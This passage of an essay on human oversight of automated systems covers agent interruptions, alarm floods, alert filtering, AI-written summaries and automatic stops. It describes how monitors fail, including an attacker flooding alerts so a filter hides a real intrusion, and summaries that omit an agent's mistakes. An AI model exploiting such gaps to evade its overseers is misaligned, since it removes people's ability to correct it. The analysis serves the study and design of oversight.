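Users interrupt agents for several reasons, not only because they have caught a mistake. The most common reason, in 32 per cent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

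The extra interruptions may not make up for the refusals lost when users switched to automatic approval. Suppose a user gets three permission requests per turn and independently refuses each with a 7 per cent chance. She would stop the agent at least once in about 20 per cent of turns, more than twice as often as experienced users interrupt it. This comparison is very rough, because the three requests are a guess and real refusals probably come in clusters.

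It is also unclear how much experience changed anyone's behaviour. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most to trust the agent from the start.

Counting interventions can't show whether people are overseeing an agent less well, because a better agent needs fewer interventions. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been overseeing the agent just as well, with less to correct.

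The records show that many heavy users have moved from approving steps to watching the work, but not how well that watching works. Researchers could test this by planting simulated harmful actions in ordinary sessions and recording which ones users stopped. If experienced users on automatic approval stopped as many as people who approved every step, Anthropic's reading would be right. If they stopped fewer, and fewer still as the output grew, overload would be a likely reason.

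Such a test should include difficult tasks, because they are probably the hardest to judge and people may be less involved in them. In Anthropic's data on agents built by its customers, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. The company explains that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

### Matching the flow to the overseer

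How much an overseer can read also changes from hour to hour. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose a cyber defence system that would adjust for this. AI tools for cyber defence flag suspicious network activity and write out their reasoning for a person to review. The paper cites 2023 figures from the company Vectra AI that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot act on 67 per cent of them and report that 83 per cent are false.

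One example is a submarine technician who would watch a network of nearly a thousand nodes as well as operate the combat systems. Her list of alerts might put a serious intrusion next to a notice about outdated printer software. Some alerts never clear, because they come from the way the system was installed. She learns to ignore the display, which is reasonable given so many false alerts, but she may then miss a real one.

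The proposed system would estimate how busy she is from data the submarine already records, without attaching sensors to her. Tracking more than 15 other vessels or three or more manoeuvres in the past hour would count as a high load. The system would separately estimate how exposed the submarine is to attack, based on whether its outside communications are active.

For each alert, it would then choose one of four responses:

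- deal with the alert automatically and keep a record
- show the technician the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning
- ask her to check all of the reasoning
- pass the alert to experts on shore, if the submarine can reach them.

A minor alert would have to look more serious to reach her when she was busy, but could look less serious when the submarine was more exposed.

No test results support any of this. Conklin and colleagues describe their central claim, that conditions on board predict how well people review alerts, as "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". They also say the rules for estimating load need calibration. A first test could use a simulator to give technicians the same alerts during quiet and busy watches.

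The researchers recognise that a system which hides more alerts could make the technician complacent, so they would keep every hidden alert for later inspection and regularly make her review some. The risk from attackers is harder to remove. The researchers warn that an attacker might be able to influence the volume of alerts, but they also list that volume as an input to their estimate of her capacity. An attacker who flooded the display with junk might cause the system to classify her as too busy to see a minor alert, including one that the attack itself had caused.

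### Three ways to miss a fault

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as signal detection. An overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and acts when she has enough evidence. For this to work, a cue has to be available, and she has to notice it and interpret it correctly.

In the request to run a set-up script, the dangerous code isn't available to the overseer because it isn't on the screen. A faulty line in a long pull request is available, but a hurried reviewer may not notice it. At Three Mile Island, operators noticed the rising water level but misinterpreted it. Showing more data can make a cue available while also making it harder to notice.

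Signal detection theory, on which the framework draws, also separates two reasons why a reviewer might raise fewer objections. She may have become worse at telling good work from bad, or she may want stronger evidence before she objects. The usual measure of her ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of bad items she flags and F is the share of good items she flags. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Here are three imaginary reviewers:

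| Reviewer | Bad changes flagged | Good changes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and quick to object | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| Equally alert but slower to object | 50% | 1.7% | 2.12 |
| Less able to tell good from bad | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |

The second and third reviewers miss the same number of bad changes, but they need different help. The second could simply lower her threshold, while the third may need more time, better information or a rest. Nobody can place the reviewers in the study by He and colleagues, or the users of Claude Code, in this table without knowing which of the approved changes and actions were bad.

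Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. They didn't test whether exposing such weaknesses helps overseers catch more mistakes.

### When the law requires an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. An overseer can reduce those risks only if she can recognise a harmful output and stop it in time.

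For some AI systems, it is fair to assume that the overseer can check the output. A radiologist who checks an AI-generated report has the patient's scan in front of her and knows what bleeding in the brain looks like. The assumption would be a poor one for someone who oversees 20 agents and has time to read only a tenth of what they write, even if she is formally responsible for all of it.

Gaube and colleagues cite Green's (2022) more basic criticism that oversight may not be humanly possible in some situations. They add that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it. Bainbridge had made much the same point about the operator who must check a computer that decides faster than she can follow. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting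 agents.

One recommendation is to have several layers of oversight, so that some people check individual outputs while others look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system when they find a problem. Looking for patterns takes far less reading and can reveal problems with the system, but it misses many individual faults. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes in a week, 40 of them faulty, and an overseer reads 50 chosen at random. She can expect to find two faulty changes, which may be enough to show that the agents need attention, but the other 38 will still be in the program.

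## What keeps an overseer's understanding intact?

An overseer who is shown everything may not have time to understand it. If a filter removes some of the data, she has to trust the filter and usually can't see its mistakes. Plants, hospitals and researchers have tried several remedies, each of which addresses only some of the causes of poor oversight.

### What a filter saves and what it hides

Suppose a plant sets off 1,000 alarms in a day, 20 of which matter, and the operator has time to read 250. If she picks alarms at random, she can expect to find five of the 20. If a filter first removes 800 alarms, including two that matter, she can read all 200 that remain and find the other 18 that matter.

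She would be better off without the filter only if it hid more than 15 of the 20, so even a mediocre filter may help during an alarm flood. But when she read at random, she had some chance of seeing any given alarm. If the filter always drops a certain kind of alarm, she will never see that kind, however carefully she works. The filter's rules are also most likely to be wrong in a situation its designers didn't foresee, which is when her oversight matters most.

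The overseer still has time to check 50 more alarms each day, and could use it to check a random sample of the hidden ones. On any one day, her sample has about a 12 per cent chance of including at least one of the two important alarms that the filter hid. If the filter keeps making the same mistakes, that chance rises to about 98 per cent over 30 days. Sampling will therefore show the plant's staff that the filter needs repair, though it will rarely save a particular day's production.

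A display can also fade less important items while keeping them on the screen. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) describes an air-defence display that used fairly simple rules to judge how threatening each aircraft was and faded the symbols of the less threatening ones. Users performed substantially better with it. An operator who has reason to doubt the rules can still look at a faded aircraft. Fading works for a map that fits on one screen, but it would help little with an analyst's 42,000 documents.

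### Limits on alarms

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated the Milford Haven explosion and has published principles for designing alarms. Under these principles, every alarm should direct the operator to a condition that needs timely assessment or action, and should have a defined response. It should go off early enough for the operator to carry out that response before the situation gets worse. The alarm system as a whole should accommodate human abilities and limits.

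Industry bodies have turned the last principle into numbers. The best-known sources are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, and ISA 18.2, an American standard. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their limits into targets for large plants with a central control room:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes of normal running | About 1 | More than 2 |
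| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as a day | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

The centre gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood, and considers the flood over when the rate drops below five. The two operators at Milford Haven had 275 alarms in 11 minutes, which works out at 125 each per ten minutes. (The centre used the third edition of the EEMUA guide. A fourth, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), has since replaced it.)

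Many plants have had far more alarms than these targets allow. Energy Institute (2011) compared EEMUA's recommended average of 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. The gap was wider at peak times, with 350 alarms in ten minutes in the power industry against EEMUA's recommended maximum of ten.

A plant can often greatly reduce the number of alarms with little effort by first dealing with what engineers call "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. If the level in the tank hovers around an alarm setting, the alarm may switch on and off all day, and a short delay or a small dead band around the setting will stop it. An operator can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. She loses very little understanding this way. A full review, in which a team asks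 why each alarm exists, is harder. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that it takes a lot of resources, and that in existing plants it is often unclear why anyone created an alarm.

### Do fewer alarms make operators better?

Limits on alarm rates existed before researchers tested them. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a Chemical Processing article by two of the people involved, describes experiments at Louisiana State University with a simulated pipeline. Students responded equally fast to one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but significantly more slowly to 20.

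*Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) reports on 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators who worked for an hour at a time at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, and response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms. The lowest rate therefore required less than five minutes of work in every ten, while the highest required about 13. At that rate a queue built up, mostly of low-priority alarms.

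Chemical Processing therefore calls the official limits conservative. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* also found a jump in response time at 20 alarms, but recommends no more than one a minute. This caution seems justified because the professionals had no other duties during the test, as the article points out, and answering alarms one by one is easier than working out what single fault has set off 30 of them. The experiments measured how many alarms a person can answer, which may be well above the number she can understand.

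Studies that went further and removed alarms have had disappointing results. In *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000) tested six two-person crews of nuclear operators with eight combinations of alarm display, alarm reduction and suppression. Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively, and the differences in design had few significant effects on the plant, the crews' work or their situation awareness. O'Hara and colleagues think this was because the systems were generally well designed and crews adapted how they gathered information to each one. A comparison between good alarm systems can't show how much harm a bad one does, and six crews are too few to reveal small effects.

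Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, argue that reducing the number of alarms deprives operators of information. They cite a study by Sanquist and Fujita in which a new system colour-coded the alarms and removed 80 per cent of them. Operators using it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. An alarm that requires no action may still help an operator follow what the process is doing, and without it she has to look for that information herself.

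In one experiment, 45 volunteers sorted a stream of alarm messages into targets and non-targets while also comparing pictures of rotated shapes. Whether 2, 6 or 10 per cent of the messages were targets made no significant difference, but people detected targets less well when a message arrived every second than when one arrived every four or eight seconds.

Stanton and colleagues conclude that designers should focus more on defining alarms better and less on blocking them. But blocking some alarms also slows the rate at which the rest arrive. They quote an estimate that a major incident in a nuclear power station can produce 50 to 300 alarms a minute. Removing 80 per cent of 50 leaves one every six seconds, which is well within the range where the volunteers did well. Removing 80 per cent of 300 still leaves one a second, so the same filter could make the alarms manageable in one incident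 and be almost useless in another.

Hospitals have had mixed results too. One intensive care unit changed its default alarm settings and gave its nurses standard training. Alarms fell by 24 per cent, from 64,500 to 49,319, but *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* concludes that the changes were not enough to improve alarm fatigue. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, nurses wore a smartwatch that helped them sort alarms by urgency, and their median response time to alarms that needed action fell from 8.12 minutes to 3.27. The two studies measured different things, but they suggest that knowing which alarms matter may help nurses more than hearing a quarter fewer alarms.

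Alarm management is still worth doing, because the easiest alarms to cut carry almost no information. But it only addresses data overload. Operators at a plant that meets every target in the table may still understand the plant poorly, and because they see so few alarms, they will also get less practice in dealing with them.

### Displays that show how readings relate

Many older control rooms showed operators all the data they needed but scattered it, so operators could not see how the readings were related. Ecological interface design is a method for designing displays that show those relationships. According to *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced it in process control to help operators cope with complexity and with events that designers of automatic controls had not anticipated.

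For the 1,000-litre tank, the designer would start from a physical law, the conservation of mass:

change in volume per minute = inflow − outflow

A traditional display puts each number beside its pipe on a diagram of the plant. An ecological display might draw the inflow as a horizontal bar 40 units long and, below it, the outflow as a bar 25 units long, with a line joining the ends of the two bars. The line is vertical when the flows are equal and slants more the more they differ, so its slant shows how fast the level should rise. A second line beside it shows how fast the level is actually rising, and the two lines are parallel if the tank is intact.

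When the tank leaks, the first line still shows 15 litres a minute, but the level is rising at only 10, so the two lines no longer match. The operator still has to find out why.

An alarm works only for faults that somebody anticipated. Because mass is always conserved, a leak will show up as a mismatch in a mass balance even if nobody anticipated it. No screen at Milford Haven showed such a balance.

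These displays take a lot of work to design, and they need both instruments that measure the right things and a law to display. Code as a whole obeys no such law, but parts of a program have something similar. In a payment system, for example, the money that leaves one account must equal the money that arrives in another, plus any fees. A display could show a developer those totals regardless of what her coding agent had written.

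In an industry study that Buddaraju cites, operators dealt with leaks, power failures and broken equipment in 41 per cent less time with an improved interface. But Bainbridge suspected that a very easy-to-read display might leave people with shallow knowledge, and a short test can't rule that out.

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month study in which people ran a simulated heating and water-flow process, using either an ecological display or a traditional piping diagram. They started it up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with both routine and unusual faults. In *A longitudinal study of the effects of ecological interface design*, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1998) looked at what these people had learned about how the process worked. Those who thought about the display's feedback could build up well-organised knowledge and control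 the process well, while those who took a superficial approach could end up with shallow knowledge and perform badly.

Bainbridge was therefore partly right. A good display neither causes nor prevents shallow knowledge. The participants fell into these habits on their own, so the study doesn't show whether a plant could make a superficial user thoughtful by instructing her to reflect.

### Summaries for an emergency team

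When there is too much to read, someone can summarize it. Van de Walle, Brugghemans and Comes (2016), in *Improving situation awareness in crisis response teams*, tested this with professional police, fire and medical officers in Belgium. Sixteen teams of four, each made up of a coordinator and one commander from each service, spent 50 minutes on an imaginary emergency. It was either a derailed train leaking hazardous materials near a scout event or a fire in a crowded bar.

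Half the teams got a summary every five minutes containing only information they had already received. In half the teams, all information went to the coordinator, who decided what to pass on. In the others, each commander directly received the information for their own service, and the coordinator had to get it from the commanders.

Every ten minutes, the researchers paused the exercise and asked people to rate three things from 1 to 7: how well they understood the situation (*U*), how much it demanded of their attention (*D*) and how much attention they had available (*A*). The score for situation awareness was

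SA = U − (D − A)

which can run from −5 to 13. The averages were as follows:

| Who received the information | Summaries | Whole team | Coordinator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | No | 3.43 | 2.30 |
| Commanders | Yes | 4.30 | 4.65 |
| Coordinator | No | 4.73 | 3.70 |
| Coordinator | Yes | 3.48 | 0.70 |

When everything went through the coordinator, summaries significantly lowered the scores of both the team and the coordinator. When the commanders received the information directly, scores were higher with summaries, but the difference was not statistically significant.

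Van de Walle and colleagues attribute the low scores to the demands on the coordinator, who rated those demands at 6.75 out of 7 when summaries were added to everything else. This makes sense, because a coordinator who already received every message now had to read the summaries as well. But when the commanders had the messages, the coordinator might first learn of some of them from a summary.

These scores don't show that the teams understood less, because the formula gives a busy person a lower awareness score even if her understanding is the same. About half of the coordinators' three-point drop came from the two attention ratings. The two experienced observers who watched each team rated the teams' understanding highest in the condition where the teams rated it lowest. Nobody asked the teams factual questions, such as how many scouts were missing, which could have settled whether the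 teams or the observers were right.

The results are also less certain than the statistics suggest. The researchers analysed the 80 ratings for each condition as independent evidence, but they came from only four teams, whose members rated themselves five times each, so one confused team could have shifted a whole row of the table. The experiment is best read as a warning that a summary saves work only if it lets the reader stop reading something else.

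### Summaries that a machine writes

Overseers usually read an AI system's summary instead of the original. An average instruction to Claude Code creates ten minutes of reading, which a 150-word summary would cut to less than 40 seconds. But if the summary omits something the overseer would have objected to, she won't know to object.

She catches a mistake only if the summary includes it and she notices it there. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the summary includes 80 per cent of mistakes and she notices 70 per cent of those. She then catches 56 per cent. If she read the original instead, she might notice 80 per cent of the mistakes in what she read but have time for only a quarter of the text, so she would catch 20 per cent. An imperfect summary can therefore help her catch many more mistakes than an original she doesn't have time to finish.

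As with the filter, the danger is that omissions follow a pattern. If an agent misunderstood its task, its summary will probably repeat the misunderstanding. Readers may find a missing sentence in a summary as hard to notice as a missing step in a chain of reasoning. Summaries received high clarity ratings in the 2025 test, but those ratings don't show whether anything was missing.

A developer can reduce this risk by using an ordinary program to list every file the agent deleted, every test that failed and every message it sent outside the company, since these are all matters of record. The model can then summarise the rest and link each claim to the output that supports it. To test this, researchers could plant mistakes in an agent's output, give some overseers the summary and others the original with the same time limit, and count how many mistakes each group finds.

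Overseers also need help when they come back to a system after doing something else, because the liquid levels, aircraft or code they oversee may have changed in the meantime. St. John and Smallman report that people who watched a simulated airspace without any aid missed 30 per cent of significant changes even while they were watching, and up to 48 per cent of those that took place during interruptions of 30 seconds or two minutes. Someone returning to the screen has to compare it with her memory of how it looked before, and she probably never memorised most of it.

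St. John and Smallman say that pop-up alerts help little, and favour a display that keeps an explicit history of changes so that users can choose what to look at first. Someone must define which changes are significant, so the history is another filter and needs the same occasional checks.

### Making people commit before they see the answer

Besides changing what the overseer sees with filters, displays and summaries, designers can change what she does. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested what they called cognitive forcing, designing a tool so that people have to think before accepting its advice. One version made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion. Another made them wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they asked.

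People who used these versions followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best. A company that chose its tools by user preference would therefore tend to choose ones that led users to follow more wrong suggestions. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than people who don't, so the overseers who most needed help would get the least from the better tools.

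The apartment experiment in which people first set their own prices supports the same conclusion. In both cases, people had their own answer to compare with the machine's.

Having the overseer do the job herself before she checks the machine's version addresses automation bias directly and keeps her involved. It also takes up the time that the automation was supposed to save. If she has too many answers to check, she could do this for only a few, but she would have to decide which ones.

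In the grading workshops described earlier, Faas and colleagues found that participants felt better about making sure borderline cases got a fair mark than about checking every answer. They wanted to contribute something, not just confirm the AI's work. Giving overseers the borderline cases would use their judgement where it is likely to change the result. However, if the AI decides which cases are borderline, overseers will never see the mistakes it makes confidently, so they should also mark a few random answers without seeing the AI's marks.

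### Sharing the work and keeping in practice

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does as circumstances change. Parasuraman and colleagues list several ways to trigger it. A particular event, such as the start of an attack, can trigger it, but someone must have foreseen that event, and the trigger doesn't depend on how the operator is coping. The automation can also respond to physical signs of her workload, to a computer model's predictions of when she will need help, or to her performance, as it did in their experiment with uncrewed vehicles.

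The experiment shows that adaptive automation can relieve a busy person, but its missions lasted only about five minutes, too short to show what happens to her skills. A system that only takes work away will leave her with less practice. To maintain her skills, it would also have to return work when she is less busy, and warn her early enough that she can understand what the process is doing before she takes control.

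A plant can keep an operator's understanding intact without a sophisticated program by scheduling regular manual work. If she fills a tank by hand only when its controller fails, she may do it just once in five years. An hour of manual control every month would give her 60 sessions in that time. She will do the job less smoothly than the controller, so the plant should choose quiet periods and accept some loss of efficiency. For tasks where a clumsy adjustment could hurt someone, it has to use a simulator.

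The content of simulator training matters as much as its frequency. A simulator had strengthened the Three Mile Island operators' mistaken belief, and practising instrument faults did not seem to have helped the pilots Casner and colleagues tested. Exercises should include faults new to the trainees and readings that contradict each other.

Exercises should also be hard enough to reveal differences in skill. In the Louisiana experiments, professionals and students handled ten alarms in ten minutes about equally well, but the professionals were about twice as fast with 20 alarms. If a plant relied on exercises that were too easy, its operators could lose their skills without anyone noticing.

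Of the remedies in this section, only practice restores a faded skill or teaches one that a new operator never had. It doesn't reduce the number of alarms, but a skilled operator can handle more of them at once.

### When to slow down or stop

Sometimes no display, summary or training will be enough, because the overseer doesn't have time to notice a problem, understand it and act before it causes harm. The tank operator had about 25 minutes before her tank was full. At a net inflow of 400 litres a minute, she would have had 57 seconds, too little time for a better screen to help much.

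The regulator says an alarm must leave time for a response. If no setting for the high-level alarm would give her enough time, the plant shouldn't rely on an alarm and a person to prevent an overflow. It could run the pump more slowly, since halving the net inflow doubles the time she has. If it can't slow the pump enough, it should fit a switch that automatically closes the inlet when the tank is nearly full.

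Overseers need more than time. Faas and colleagues draw on an account by Sterz and others, in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own state (such as not being exhausted) and the motivation to do the job properly. A display can supply some of the knowledge, but it can't give authority to someone whose manager overrules every stoppage, or keep someone alert through a tenth hour of watching.

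Software companies can slow their systems more easily than most plants can. A team can let each developer start only as many agents as she can review. It can also limit what each agent can do. An overseer may overlook one dangerous deletion among hundreds of harmless commands, but she doesn't need to catch it if the agent has no permission to delete anything outside a temporary copy of the files. Such limits reduce how much she has to check without hiding anything from her. However, they also lower output and prevent the agent from doing some jobs.

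An automatic stop works only if the system has a safe state to stop in. A tank's inlet can be closed and a coding agent can wait indefinitely, but an airliner has to keep flying, so its pilots need the skill to manage without the automation. Even where stopping is safe, a switch that trips too readily interrupts production, and managers may be tempted to disable it. A switch that almost never trips may fail unnoticed, while the operator pays less attention to the tank's level because she relies on the switch. The plant therefore has to test the switch regularly, and somebody has to watch the tank during the test.
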